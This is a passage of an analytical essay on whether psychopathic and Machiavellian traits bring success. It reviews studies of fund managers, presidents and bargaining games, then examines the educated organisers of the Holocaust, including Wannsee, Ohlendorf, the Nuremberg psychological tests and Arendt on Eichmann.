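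Investment returns are a more objective measure of fund managers' success. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner coded videos of interviews with 101 managers and compared the results with ten years of returns. Fortune (2017), which confuses "psychopathic" with "psychotic", reports that the average return was 7.27 per cent and that managers high in psychopathy returned 0.88 per cent less. If these are annual figures and the gap is in percentage points, $1 million would grow over ten years to about $2.02 million with an average manager and $1.86 million with one high in psychopathy.

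Both studies count against the idea that ruthlessness brings success in competitive work, but they don't show that psychopathic people fail to get such work. The more psychopathic fund managers had persuaded investors to trust them with large amounts of money, and they were still running funds. As with the senators, the people who coded the videos judged how someone came across on camera, not what he did when a client's interests conflicted with his own.

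### Bold presidents

The best-known study of psychopathic traits in politics is more favourable to them. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) studied the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. Two of the researchers, Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer, had earlier asked experts, including historians and biographers, to fill in personality tests on behalf of the presidents they knew most about. According to Pew Research Center, 120 experts answered nearly 600 questions. Lilienfeld and colleagues used these answers to estimate two groups of traits: fearless dominance (much the same as boldness) and impulsive antisociality. They judged the presidents' performance mainly from two surveys of historians, by the broadcaster C-SPAN in 2009 and Siena College in 2010, according to eScienceCommons (2012).

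Presidents with more fearless dominance were rated higher on overall performance, leadership, persuasiveness, crisis management and relations with Congress. Impulsive antisociality was mostly unrelated to rated performance, but presidents with more of it were more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to tolerate unethical behaviour by subordinates.

Theodore Roosevelt ranked first among US presidents in fearless dominance, followed by John F. Kennedy and Franklin D. Roosevelt. Popular Science's *Fearless Dominance* (2012) lists the rest of the top ten, including Rutherford B. Hayes, Zachary Taylor and Martin Van Buren. Historians usually rank all three in the lower half of presidents, so fearless dominance evidently doesn't guarantee a good reputation.

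The link may also be partly circular. The personality and performance ratings came from different surveys, but the experts in both had read much the same books. Biographers who admire Theodore Roosevelt may describe his decisions as fearless but call similar decisions by a failed president rash. And the study can't show whether boldness helps people win elections, because it has no ratings of losing candidates to compare with those of the presidents.

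A more basic objection is that fearless dominance isn't psychopathy. A person can be socially confident, calm in a crisis and physically brave while caring about others and keeping promises. Lilienfeld replied that psychopathy is a combination of traits, and that fearless dominance can contribute to reckless violence in one person and skilful leadership in another. He may be right that boldness makes a callous person more effective, but to show this, one would have to compare bold presidents who were callous with bold presidents who weren't. The study supports the claim that boldness is useful in a president, but it doesn't show that a lack of conscience is useful too.

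Judgements of politicians from a distance can be unreliable. *Voters' Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton* (Jose, Roseman and colleagues, 2025) reports how 159 Trump voters and 154 Clinton voters rated both candidates soon after the 2016 election. Each group saw few psychopathic tendencies in its own candidate and many in the other. Voters with strongly authoritarian beliefs saw few in Trump and tended to vote for him. A second dataset gave the same results.

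The voters had watched the same campaign and disagreed about which candidate was the psychopath. Historians know far more about their subjects than these voters did, but they also have political loyalties, and they can't interview long-dead presidents such as Zachary Taylor.

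## Are Machiavellian people skilled manipulators?

Machiavellians are reputed to be patient schemers. If they are, they would be the cold but controlled manipulators who are hard to find among people with high PCL-R scores. The Mach-IV doesn't test skill at manipulation, so the evidence has to come from how high scorers behave.

Richard Christie began the research in 1955 to understand the leaders of extremist political and religious movements. He found many studies of followers but few of leaders. He guessed that a good manipulator would have little feeling for the people he deals with, little concern for conventional morality, no serious mental illness and no strong commitment to an ideology. He then read old writers on power, including the Indian strategist Kautilya and the Chinese statesman Shang Yang, before settling on Machiavelli as his model. With Florence Geis and other colleagues,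 he turned advice like theirs into the statements of the Mach-IV, and tested high and low scorers in dozens of experiments. He and Geis published the results in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970).

According to *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, nine of the Mach-IV's 20 statements are about deceit, nine about human nature and two about morality. People lose points for agreeing that most people are basically good and kind, or that there is no excuse for lying. The same paper describes the scale as a measure of competence in "Machiavellian Intelligence", but someone who approves of lying and is bad at it could get a top score.

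### Ten dollars for two people

In the Ten Dollar Game, the experimenters put ten one-dollar bills on a table in front of three players: a high, a middle and a low scorer on the questionnaire. The money went to any two players who agreed on how to split it between them, and the third got nothing. Players could break off a deal and start again with someone else.

If scores on the questionnaire were unrelated to winnings, each type of player should have won about $3.33 on average. High scorers won $5.57, middle scorers $3.14 and low scorers $1.29. A player who joined every winning pair and always split the money equally would have averaged $5, so the high scorers must sometimes have taken more than half.

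This difference is large, but it comes from only seven groups of three. *The effects of Machiavellianism and locus of control on bargaining behavior*, a dissertation, reports a larger experiment with three-person coalitions. It compared 45 high scorers who tended to attribute outcomes to outside forces with 45 low scorers who tended to credit themselves. The two groups didn't differ in whom they preferred as partners, which alliances they formed or how they divided the money. A fatalistic attitude may have cancelled out any advantage the high scorers had, so this isn't quite a failed replication.

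Christie and Geis didn't claim that high scorers always win. After comparing their experiments, they concluded that high scorers do best under three conditions:

- They deal with the other person face to face.
- The rules leave room to improvise, so that players can choose what to offer and when.
- The situation stirs up feelings that have nothing to do with winning.

The third condition matters most for the question of skill. In another of their games, players acted as legislators and traded votes on various issues. High scorers did better than low scorers when the issues were emotional, such as military conscription, but not when they were trivial. The low scorers evidently bargained well enough when the issues didn't upset them. Christie and Geis called the high scorers' detachment the "cool syndrome". If Christie and Geis were right, high scorers win largely because their opponents get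 distracted.

### Able to manipulate, or just willing?

Some experiments suggest that high scorers are better at manipulating people. In *Machiavellianism and Manipulative Interpersonal Behavior in Children*, Dorothea Braginsky (1970) offered ten-year-olds money for each bitter cracker they could persuade another child to eat. Those who scored high on a children's version of the questionnaire persuaded the other child to eat more crackers. But the children chose their own methods, so low scorers may have done worse because they were unwilling to lie about the taste rather than because they lacked skill.

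Geis and Moon (1981), in *Machiavellianism and Deception*, came closer to isolating skill. They filmed students denying that they knew about a theft, some truthfully and some not, and showed the films to other people. Viewers were more likely to believe liars who had scored high on Machiavellianism than liars who had scored low. All the liars told much the same lie, so a greater willingness to lie can't easily explain the difference. But the low scorers may have felt guiltier and let it show.

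High scorers don't seem to be good at reading people, although one might expect a general talent for manipulation to include that skill. *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism* (Paal and Bereczkei, 2007) found no relationship between Machiavellianism and the ability to follow the beliefs and intentions of characters in stories. *Investigating Theory of Mind deficits in nonclinical psychopathy and Machiavellianism* (Ali and Chamorro-Premuzic, 2010) found that high scorers were somewhat worse at recognising emotions. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis, found that Machiavellian people also tend to have lower emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and manage emotions in oneself and others. The meta-analyses of IQ showed that they are no more intelligent in general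 than other people.

*Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (2007), by Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, introduced a questionnaire about manipulating people's feelings, for example by making someone feel guilty. Machiavellian people reported more of this behaviour, but people with high emotional intelligence didn't. People who reported more manipulation therefore didn't generally understand emotions better.

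Machiavellian people show the same willingness to exploit others in economic games. Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002), in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, had pairs of strangers play a trust game once. The first player could end the game with a modest, equal payment for both, or let the second player decide. The second player could then share a larger sum, leaving both better off, or keep it and leave the first player worse off. Machiavellianism made no difference to whether first players trusted their partners. Among second players, more than half of the low and average scorers shared the money, while the high scorers overwhelmingly kept it.

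Keeping the money took no skill, since nobody had to persuade or deceive anyone and the players would not meet again. A good strategist would have to notice whether a game will be repeated, because that can change whether cheating pays. Suppose the safe payment is $10 each, sharing gives the first player $15 and the second $25, and cheating gives the second player $40. In a single game, cheating pays the second player $15 more than sharing. But if the same pair plays repeatedly and the first player never trusts a cheat again, the cheat's advantage disappears by the second round ($50 either way), and after three rounds he has $60, while a sharer would have $75.

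There is some evidence that Machiavellian people notice what others do or could do to them, and adjust. In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* (2007), Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues had about two dozen men divide money with a partner who could punish them in some rounds but not in others. The more Machiavellian men gave little when they couldn't be punished and much more when they could, and they earned more overall. In *Machiavellian people's success results from monitoring their partners* (2012), Czibor and Bereczkei used a game in which players pay into a common pot that everyone then shares. People who scored high on Machiavellianism adjusted their payments to what the others did and finished with more money. *Anti-Sociality Increases Strategic Game Play* links strategic play to an antisocial profile that combines high Machiavellianism with low empathy, trustworthiness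 and agreeableness, so it doesn't show how much Machiavellianism contributes.

In *Machiavellianism*, Bereczkei links the trait to strategic thinking and flexible long-term decisions. The games support the claim about flexibility, but a laboratory session lasts no more than a couple of hours, so careers are a better test of long-term strategy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people. Machiavellianism correlated at −.07 with job performance, so in a random pair of employees the more Machiavellian one would be the better performer about 48 per cent of the time. It correlated more strongly with harmful behaviour at work, such as theft and sabotage (.25).

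*Do Bad Guys Get Ahead or Fall Behind?* (Spurk, Keller and Hirschi, 2016) surveyed 793 early-career employees in Germany and found that the more Machiavellian ones were somewhat more likely to hold leadership positions. They may have schemed their way up, or wanted the positions more. Either way, the results at work give little support to the idea that Machiavellian people are master manipulators who outplay everyone around them for years. The evidence better supports describing them as willing to exploit people, calm while doing it, and good at adapting when the incentives are clear.

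### Patient schemers or ordinary psychopaths?

The psychologists Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus think that psychopaths act on impulse, while Machiavellians, as their image suggests, plan, build alliances and protect their reputations. *The Dark Triad*, from Paulhus's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes Machiavellians as so self-controlled that they rarely do anything openly antisocial.

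Jones and Paulhus gave people chances to cheat for money. When there was little risk of getting caught, people high in any of the dark triad traits cheated more. When punishment was a serious risk, only psychopathy predicted cheating. In a further experiment, Machiavellian people also cheated despite the risk, but only after a tiring task meant to deplete their self-control. That result is doubtful, because large attempts to replicate this kind of depletion have mostly failed. The difference between safe and risky cheating doesn't depend on that result, and it fits what Spitzer and colleagues found when partners could punish.

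*Is Machiavellianism dead or dormant?* (2022) develops this into a general account that Machiavellians misbehave only where they stand to gain more than they lose. The account is plausible but hard to test outside the laboratory. A Machiavellian employee with a clean record may be waiting for a better opportunity, or he may simply be honest at work. Researchers need to say in advance which situations should tempt him.

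Joshua Miller and his colleagues argue in *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism: A Distinction Without a Difference?* (2017) that existing Machiavellianism questionnaires don't identify the people Jones and Paulhus describe. Experts describe the typical Machiavellian as more deliberate and self-disciplined than the typical psychopath. But Miller and his colleagues found that scores on Machiavellianism and psychopathy questionnaires were related to other personality traits in nearly the same way. People who scored high on the Machiavellianism questionnaires also tended to be impulsive and disorganised, like those who scored high on psychopathy.

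Plenty of other evidence supports them. Skinner (1988), in *Personality Correlates of Machiavellianism*, had already found that people with high Machiavellianism scores also scored higher on psychopathy. Muris, Merckelbach and colleagues (2017), in the meta-analysis *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, put the correlation between the two traits at .58, so each score accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. *Mama Mach and Papa Mach*, a paper about parents, cites several studies in which Machiavellian people were low in conscientiousness (being organised, careful and persistent). Persson (2019), in *The Latent Structure of the Dark Triad*, argues for treating Machiavellianism and psychopathy as one trait.

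Both sides could be right. Patient, calculating people of the kind Christie imagined may well exist, even if his questionnaire can't be used to distinguish them from impulsive people who also think badly of others. Either kind of person would probably disagree with a statement such as "most people are basically good and kind".

Researchers have tried to fix this in different ways with two newer questionnaires. Miller's group based the Five-Factor Machiavellianism Inventory on the experts' description. It measures antagonism (being manipulative, selfish and callous), planfulness, and agency, which includes ambition and confidence. High scorers look less like psychopaths and more like the Machiavellians of theory, partly because being organised raises their score. The inventory therefore can't show that manipulative people are usually good planners. It is better suited to finding the ones who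 are, but researchers need to look at the three parts separately, because an ambitious and well-organised person could get a fairly high total without being very manipulative.

*Two-Dimensional Machiavellianism* instead separates what people believe from what they are willing to do. Its Views scale measures cynicism about others, and its Tactics scale measures willingness to use unscrupulous methods. People with high Views scores tended to be misanthropic, emotionally unstable and unhappy. People with high Tactics scores were more psychopathic, less conscientious and less willing to return favours. Neither group seems much like a calm strategist. Because the two dimensions are distinct, a high total on an older scale could come from a cynical person who harms nobody or an exploitative person with no strong views about others.

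### What the cynic has thought about

Machiavellians are still an unusual case because they are cynical. A person who agrees that people can't be trusted and that lying is often sensible has an opinion about how the world works, and may have reasons for it. Perhaps his parents punished him harshly, or a partner cheated him, and he concluded that decent people get exploited. He would then have reflected and reached a bad conclusion, like the car seller who thought the matter over and decided that his silence was fair. Psychopaths, in contrast, are usually pictured as never having considered the moral question.

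It is unknown how many high scorers are like this, because people can agree with a cynical statement in a few seconds without thinking about it. Cynical views are linked to unhappiness, which suggests that some people's cynicism reflects their mood. Others may have adopted cynical views to excuse what they were already doing.

The trust game gives one reason to suspect that high scorers use cynicism as an excuse. If they exploited people mainly because they expected to be exploited, they should have refused to trust strangers in the first role, but in the experiment by Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues they trusted about as often as anyone else. A low opinion of human nature also doesn't justify keeping the money in the second role, because the other player has already taken the risk of trusting them and can't do any further harm. However, another trust experiment found almost the reverse, with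 Machiavellianism predicting distrust but not untrustworthiness, which fits sincere cynicism much better.

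## Why were so many organisers of the Holocaust highly educated?

Many of the educated men who organised the murder of the European Jews argued at length that they were right. As with cynics, it is hard to tell whether these arguments were their reasons or their excuses. Unlike most people in studies of psychopathy and Machiavellianism, they also left a detailed record of what they planned and carried out over several years.

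On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa by Lake Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Reinhard Heydrich called the meeting. He ran the Reich Security Main Office (RSHA), which combined the secret police, the criminal police and the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. In *The Participants*, Jasch and Kreutzmüller report that ten of the men had been to university and eight of those had doctorates. They caution that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is today.

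The fifteen discussed how to carry out the policy, not whether to, and none of them objected, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wannsee Conference and the "Final Solution"*. The House of the Wannsee Conference's *The participants of the Wannsee Conference* describes practical suggestions that some of them made. Josef Bühler, a doctor of law from the occupation government in Poland, asked Heydrich to start there because transport would be no problem. Erich Neumann, who represented several economic ministries, wanted to put off deporting Jews who worked in firms essential to the war.

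The biographies also show which of the men had studied and when they joined the Nazi Party:

| | University | No university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SS and police | 2 | 4 |
| Ministries, occupation authorities and party chancellery | 8 | 1 |
| Joined the party in the 1920s | 3 | 1 |
| Joined in 1931 or 1932 | 0 | 3 |
| Joined after Hitler took power in 1933 | 7 | 1 |

None of the three men who directed the deportations and killings from Berlin had a degree. Heydrich was a dismissed naval officer, Heinrich Müller had trained as an aircraft mechanic, and Adolf Eichmann had been a salesman. Most of the graduates came from the civil administration, where a law degree was a common route to a senior post, so any meeting of such officials would have included many lawyers, whatever its subject.

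### The security service and the killing squads

The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of the RSHA, which had a staff of about three thousand. According to *Knowing No Limits*, Arndt's (2007) review of Wildt's book, two-thirds had attended a university, and 22 per cent had specialised in humanities subjects such as literature, history or theology. Arndt also gives a figure of 50 per cent for doctorates, but it isn't clear whether he means half of all the leaders (about 110 men) or half of those who had studied (about 74). Ingrao (2000), in *Culture de guerre, imaginaire nazi, violence génocide*, reports that over 60 per cent of the leaders of the security police and the SD more generally had been to university and 30 per cent had doctorates.

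These proportions are far above those for Germans of the same age, very few of whom had been to university. But it is fairer to compare these men with other senior officials. Eight of the nine men who came to Wannsee from outside the SS and police had been to university, so two-thirds may not have been unusual for a Berlin headquarters. The figures also don't show that studying made anyone more likely to become a murderer, since Wildt's group includes about 150 of the hundreds of thousands of Germans who had studied.

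Ingrao later wrote a book about eighty of the SD's economists, lawyers, linguists, philosophers, historians and geographers. *The Banality of Intellect* (Mieszkowski, 2013) describes how they studied the writings of Jews, Communists and Freemasons and wrote reports on German industry and agriculture before many of them went east to lead killing squads. Ingrao chose only graduates, so his book helps explain how such men thought but can't show how common they were.

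The Einsatzgruppen were four mobile killing squads that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941 and shot Jews and Communist officials. An American court at Nuremberg later tried 22 of their officers. The judges remarked on the defendants' education and counted eight lawyers, a university professor, a dentist and an opera singer among them. Graduates were common among the people who gave the orders, but uneducated men also carried them out. Mieszkowski mentions the best-known study of ordinary perpetrators, Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men*, which is about a police battalion of middle-aged, working-class men who shot Jews in Poland.

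### An economist in Ukraine

Otto Ohlendorf joined the Nazi Party in 1925, when he was about eighteen. He studied law and economics, worked as an economist and entered the SD in 1936. From 1939 he headed the RSHA department that gathered intelligence inside Germany, and from June 1941 to June 1942 he also commanded Einsatzgruppe D in southern Ukraine and Crimea.

In January 1946, Otto Ohlendorf testified for the prosecution at the main Nuremberg trial. He told the court that his units had reported killing ninety thousand men, women and children during the year he led Einsatzgruppe D (PHDN, *The testimony of Otto Ohlendorf, Einsatzgruppe D*).

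Ohlendorf then explained how his men carried out the killings. Each unit had the local Jewish council register the Jews, on the pretext that the Germans were going to resettle them. Trucks took them to an anti-tank ditch, but only as many at a time as the squad could shoot immediately, so that they would have little time to realise what was happening. This was Ohlendorf's own idea. He also insisted that his men fire together on command, because he didn't want individual soldiers to feel that they had decided to kill. Some other commanders had their men shoot victims one by one in the back of the neck, which he thought was an immense psychological burden for both the victims and the men.

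Ohlendorf showed strategic intelligence as defined at the start. He predicted what his victims would believe, how they would react when they learned the truth, and how his own men would feel afterwards, and he designed a procedure around these predictions. He considered his victims' suffering when choosing how to kill them, but nothing in this part of his testimony suggests that he saw it as a reason to stop.

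The judges at Ohlendorf's own trial acknowledged that he had never denied the killings and could not be accused of evasiveness (judgment excerpt, Mazal Library). They compared him to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde because the humane man described in court was so hard to reconcile with the commander (Mazal Library; Famous Trials, *Otto Ohlendorf*).

But he was probably less candid than they thought. Ohlendorf testified that he had received the order to kill the Jews a few days before the invasion. According to the House of the Wannsee Conference, Heydrich's first orders covered Communist functionaries and Jews old enough for military service, and the order to murder all Jews came later. Ingrao describes a similar progression in the Baltic region. Ohlendorf's defence was that he had obeyed orders, so he had a motive to claim that the full order had existed from the start.

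### The Nuremberg tests

Two Americans at the Nuremberg prison, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert, tested the defendants in the main trial on their own initiative. Both hoped to publish books about the Nazi mind.

Gilbert gave 21 men a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a standard American intelligence test. *Bats and Dancing Bears*, by Najafi and Zillmer, reports that their average IQ was 128, which would put a person in about the top 3 per cent of the population. The scores Gilbert published range from 106 for Julius Streicher, editor of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was delighted with his 138 until he found out that Schacht and Arthur Seyss-Inquart had scored higher, and he then declared the test unreliable.

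The way the prisoners were tested is a better reason to be careful with the scores. They competed with one another and asked to try again when they got something wrong, but they were also in solitary confinement and on trial for their lives. The Paris Review's *The Nazi Mind* describes cells where the light was always on and a guard watched through the door at all times. Gilbert was a social psychologist with little experience of diagnostic testing. All this could have made the scores too high or too low, but probably not by so much that the group was really of average intelligence.

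The choice of people matters more, because the 21 Nuremberg defendants who took the IQ test were mostly former ministers, military commanders and party leaders, who would probably score well above average in any country. Nobody gave the test to a comparison group of Allied ministers and admirals. Few of the defendants had organised the murder of the Jews directly, and Hitler, Himmler and Heydrich were dead. Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who took over the RSHA after Heydrich, had a doctorate in law and the second-lowest score, 113.

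The tests show that very intelligent men could serve at the top of a murderous government, but not that the organisers of the Holocaust were cleverer than other senior officials.

People have found even the weaker conclusion hard to accept. Martin Sandberger, who also held a doctorate, commanded one of the killing squads in the Baltic. Arndt reports that democratic and anti-fascist politicians in West Germany later campaigned for his pardon because they could not believe that an exceptionally bright man had committed such atrocities.

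Kelley and Gilbert also used the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. Kelley tested eight prisoners and Gilbert sixteen, five of whom Kelley had already tested, so there are records for 19 men. The two drew very different conclusions. Kelley thought the defendants were essentially sane and that men like them could be found in any country. Gilbert told Göring that he had shown himself to be a moral coward by flicking at a red spot on one card, as if to wipe away blood. Gilbert already knew what Göring had done, so he would probably have seen cowardice in almost any gesture.

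Blind readings avoid this problem. In the 1970s, the psychologist Molly Harrower mixed some of the Nazi records with other people's, and experts couldn't pick out the Nazis. She concluded that no single abnormal personality explained how the men had behaved. In 1978, Barry Ritzler found that the Nazis as a group weren't psychotic and didn't respond like depressed or anxious patients. He suggested that they might resemble "successful psychopaths", who are opportunistic without being especially impulsive or sadistic. Zillmer, who later published the records in a book with Harrower and Ritzler, makes exceptions for Rudolf Hess and perhaps Streicher, who showed signs of mental illness.

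These readings count against the idea that the Nazi leaders shared an obvious mental disorder. They are much weaker evidence that the men weren't psychopaths, because inkblots may not reveal psychopathy even when it is present. Nobody rated these prisoners on anything like the PCL-R, which didn't exist yet.

### Lawyers, careerists and believers

Three common explanations for why so many organisers were educated are that the state already employed educated people, that Nazism offered them careers, and that many of them believed in it.

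The first explanation fits the civil officials best. A government that wants to deport millions of Jews needs people to define who counts as Jewish, take their property legally and arrange the trains. The officials who already did such work had usually studied law, which explains how they got the job but not why they were willing to do it. Jasch and Kreutzmüller point out that the authorities organised the genocide as an ordinary administrative procedure, and that this division of labour let each man think of himself as only one link in a chain. Such an official resembles the car seller who adopted his dealership's rules with an easy conscience.

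Graduates also had career reasons to support the Nazis. Jobs for them were scarce in the last years of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler, and the new regime suddenly had plenty. Arndt describes students who had despised the Nazis as vulgar but dropped their doubts when those jobs became available. Seven of the ten graduates at Wannsee joined the party only after it had taken power, and Jasch and Kreutzmüller say five of them joined for opportunistic reasons.

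Joining the party late doesn't prove a lack of conviction, though. Wildt found members of the RSHA who had belonged to a far-right student group that opposed the Nazis in 1933. *Generation of the Unbound* (2002), the Hamburg Institute for Social Research's summary of his project, notes that not all of the leaders had supported the Nazis when they were young, but they had always been radicals. Some men also clearly didn't join for material gain. When Ohlendorf joined in 1925, the party was a small fringe movement with few jobs to offer.

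Historians who have studied these men closely tend to emphasise belief as a motive. Taylor (2006) examined the trial records of the 22 Einsatzgruppen officers in *From Weimar to Nuremberg* and concluded that Nazi ideas, especially antisemitism, were their main motive. Ingrao argues that the men of the SD embraced Nazism more out of fervour than calculation. Mieszkowski isn't convinced. About half of the eighty men Ingrao studied had been active in the party before they joined the SS, and only one was ever investigated for questionable beliefs, but a careerist would have been just as careful to say the right things.

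Trial testimony doesn't settle the matter, because defendants said what might help them. Taylor makes this point about Browning's policemen, who had a reason to deny that they hated Jews because West German prosecutors had to prove that a man had wanted to kill. Ohlendorf had a different incentive, since he might seem less guilty if he could persuade the judges that he had sincerely believed Germany was in mortal danger.

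A man's conduct before and after Nazism offered rewards is better evidence of his convictions. Hans Rössner, a literary scholar, wrote a dissertation attacking the "Judaization" of the circle around the poet Stefan George, and later ran the RSHA's section for culture and art. After the war he became director of publishing at Piper Verlag, where one of his authors was Hannah Arendt, a Jewish philosopher who had fled Germany. He wrote her admiring letters but never told her about his past, and he repeatedly tried to remove references to Jewishness from her books. Arndt thinks his admiration for her was probably genuine. Rössner adapted well to whoever held power, but he apparently kept some of his old convictions after they stopped helping his career.

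The university gave him his doctorate for the antisemitic dissertation, which shows that a doctorate can be poor evidence of someone's capacity for moral reflection. Far-right and antisemitic ideas were strong at many German universities, so education may have helped radicalise some of these men. An education can train people to build a careful argument without making them question its premises.

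The three explanations fit different people. The ministry officials look more like men who were already in their posts and adapted, while many leaders of the RSHA seem to have wanted to do what they did. Most of those leaders probably also had their careers in mind.

### A conscience for Germans only

If many of the organisers believed in Nazism, it is misleading to say they had no conscience. The historian Claudia Koonz argued in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that Nazism had its own moral outlook. It demanded honesty, loyalty and self-sacrifice, but only towards other members of the German people. It treated compassion for anyone else as weakness and excluded Jews from moral concern altogether.

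The clearest example is the speech that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, gave to SS generals in the occupied Polish city of Posen on 4 October 1943. He spoke openly about the extermination of the Jews. He said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together, and praised them for having endured this and remained decent. He claimed that they had a moral right, and a duty to their own people, to kill a people that wanted to kill them, but no right to take even a watch or a cigarette for themselves.

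Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, described in his diary a December 1941 meeting at which Hitler announced the annihilation of the Jews. Goebbels wrote that pity was for the German people and not for Jews. Arndt quotes Heydrich as saying that if they failed in their historical duty by being "too objective and too humane", nobody would accept this as an excuse.

In such speeches, Himmler and Heydrich assumed that their men might feel pity, and gave them a moral reason to overcome it. Psychopaths, as psychologists usually describe them, wouldn't need one. Himmler and Heydrich were appealing to their men's moral motivation and directing it towards murder. A man who found the shootings horrible but carried on out of duty was acting on what he took to be a moral judgement.

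The judgement depended partly on false beliefs. Ingrao traces these to the First World War, which most of these men were too young to fight in. They grew up with stories of a Germany surrounded by enemies who wanted to destroy it. In 1924 Werner Best, later one of Heydrich's deputies, wrote that Germany faced a French "plan of annihilation". He was still a student then and didn't join the Nazi Party until years later. By 1941, men with this view could tell themselves that shooting Jewish civilians was self-defence. As Sorvillo (2015) points out in a review titled *Believe & Destroy*, other groups with similar experiences of the war took a different path, and Ingrao doesn't really explain why.

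### Reasons or excuses?

The men may have made up these justifications to feel better about what they were doing anyway. Raul Hilberg, one of the first historians of the Holocaust, thought that such rationalisations soothed the killers' consciences. Taylor lists four that Hilberg identified: that Jews deserved punishment, that the killers had to obey orders, that their superiors bore the responsibility, and that nothing they did could change the outcome.

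Only the first of these is a claim that the killing was right, while the other three are reasons not to ask whether it was. According to Ohlendorf, Himmler gave men of the Einsatzkommandos one of those reasons in person in the late summer of 1941, when he assembled them at Nikolaev and told them that he and Hitler alone were responsible. The claim to be powerless is hard to believe because, as Hilberg himself showed, many perpetrators acted without waiting for orders.

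The justifications also changed in a suspicious way. At first, the squads mainly shot men of military age, whom they could call a threat to the army. When they began killing women and children too, they widened the justification to match. At his trial, Ohlendorf said that children had to die because they would grow up to be as dangerous as their murdered parents, but killing the parents would have created that danger. If he had worked out who was dangerous before acting, the justification should have come before the orders, but it seems to have followed them.

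Secrecy is weaker evidence of the same thing. Ohlendorf's squads filled in the graves to hide the traces, and the minutes of the Wannsee meeting refer to "evacuating" Jews to the East. People often hide what they are ashamed of, but they also hide things they are proud of when they expect others to resist, and the killers had practical reasons to deceive their victims and the outside world.

On the other side, some of the beliefs seem to have shaped behaviour. Best was writing about annihilation long before he had any killings to excuse. The rule against theft may have had some force as well, since Ohlendorf testified that his units registered valuables and sent them to Berlin. (The rule also suited the Finance Ministry, and other Germans benefited. At the army's request, his men passed the victims' watches on to soldiers at the front.)

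Probably both happened, often in the same man. Someone can sincerely believe that Jews threaten Germany and still invent new reasons whenever his orders go further than that belief would take him. In either case he isn't engaging in moral reflection as defined here, because he isn't prepared to let his conclusions change what he does. Arndt describes a culture in the RSHA in which such openness was considered a fault, scepticism and academic distance were considered harmful to the cause, and quick, unscrupulous decisions were considered a virtue. *Remarks on Premeditation and Blind Hatred*, a Yad Vashem review, says the only standard recognised by the men Wildt studied was the efficiency of their actions.

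"Corrupted reflection" describes many of the organisers better than a lack of reflection does. They thought about whether their aims were justified, and some wrote about it for years, but they started from false beliefs, left out the victims' interests and treated doubt as disloyalty. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily have helped, since it can make people better at defending a bad premise. A willingness to take objections seriously, including those of the people they were killing, might have helped.

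The description "little moral reflection" doesn't fit all of the organisers. Wilhelm Kritzinger, a lawyer and a pastor's son, represented the Reich Chancellery at the Wannsee Conference in January 1942. When investigators questioned him after the war, he acknowledged that the meeting had been criminal. If he already thought so at the time, his moral judgement was sound. He did not object at the meeting, and later that year the government promoted him to state secretary.

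## Did Eichmann fail to think, or did he believe in what he did?

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews from his office in Berlin, and people have argued more about his mind than about any other Holocaust organiser's. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Argentina in May 1960. A court in Jerusalem tried him between April and December 1961 and sentenced him to death. Hannah Arendt covered the trial for The New Yorker and subtitled her 1963 book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, "A Report on the Banality of Evil". She argued that Eichmann failed to think about what he was doing. Many readers took her to mean that he was a dull clerk who followed orders, which is easier to refute.

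### What Arendt meant by thoughtlessness

Arendt thought Eichmann's decisive flaw was that he could hardly ever see anything from another person's point of view. For example, he explained at length to Captain Less, the German Jewish policeman who questioned him in Israel, why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel in the SS, and expected sympathy for his bad luck.

Eichmann also told Less about Storfer, a representative of Vienna's Jews who had worked with him for years and ended up in Auschwitz. Eichmann visited Storfer there, told him he couldn't get him out, and arranged for him to sweep the gravel paths and rest on a bench. Eichmann remembered this as a "normal, human encounter" that had given him great inner joy. Storfer was dead six weeks later, apparently shot.

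Arendt connected this blindness with the way Eichmann talked. He apologised to the court that officialese was his only language, and he always described each important event in the same stock phrases. At the end of the war he said he would jump into his grave laughing because he had five million deaths on his conscience. Later he offered to hang himself in public as a warning to antisemites. According to Arendt, he saw no contradiction, because each phrase had lifted his spirits when he used it.

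The judges thought Eichmann's empty talk covered up other thoughts. Arendt replied that a man with such a poor memory could hardly have kept up the act so consistently. This argument is weak because a defendant with a prepared story would repeat himself too.

Arendt said that Eichmann was not stupid, and she did not think his crimes were ordinary. The legal philosopher David Luban points out in *Arendt After Jerusalem* that "banal" described the man, not what he did. Arendt also rejected the defence that he was only a cog in a machine, and she agreed that he should hang.

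Arendt didn't define "the banality of evil" until 1971. Luban quotes her explanation that it referred to enormous crimes that nobody could trace to "wickedness, pathology, or ideological conviction in the doer". She claimed both that Eichmann couldn't think from other people's standpoint and that no deep conviction drove him. Much of the later dispute comes from treating evidence that he had deep convictions as evidence that he could think from other people's standpoint.

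### Kant for household use

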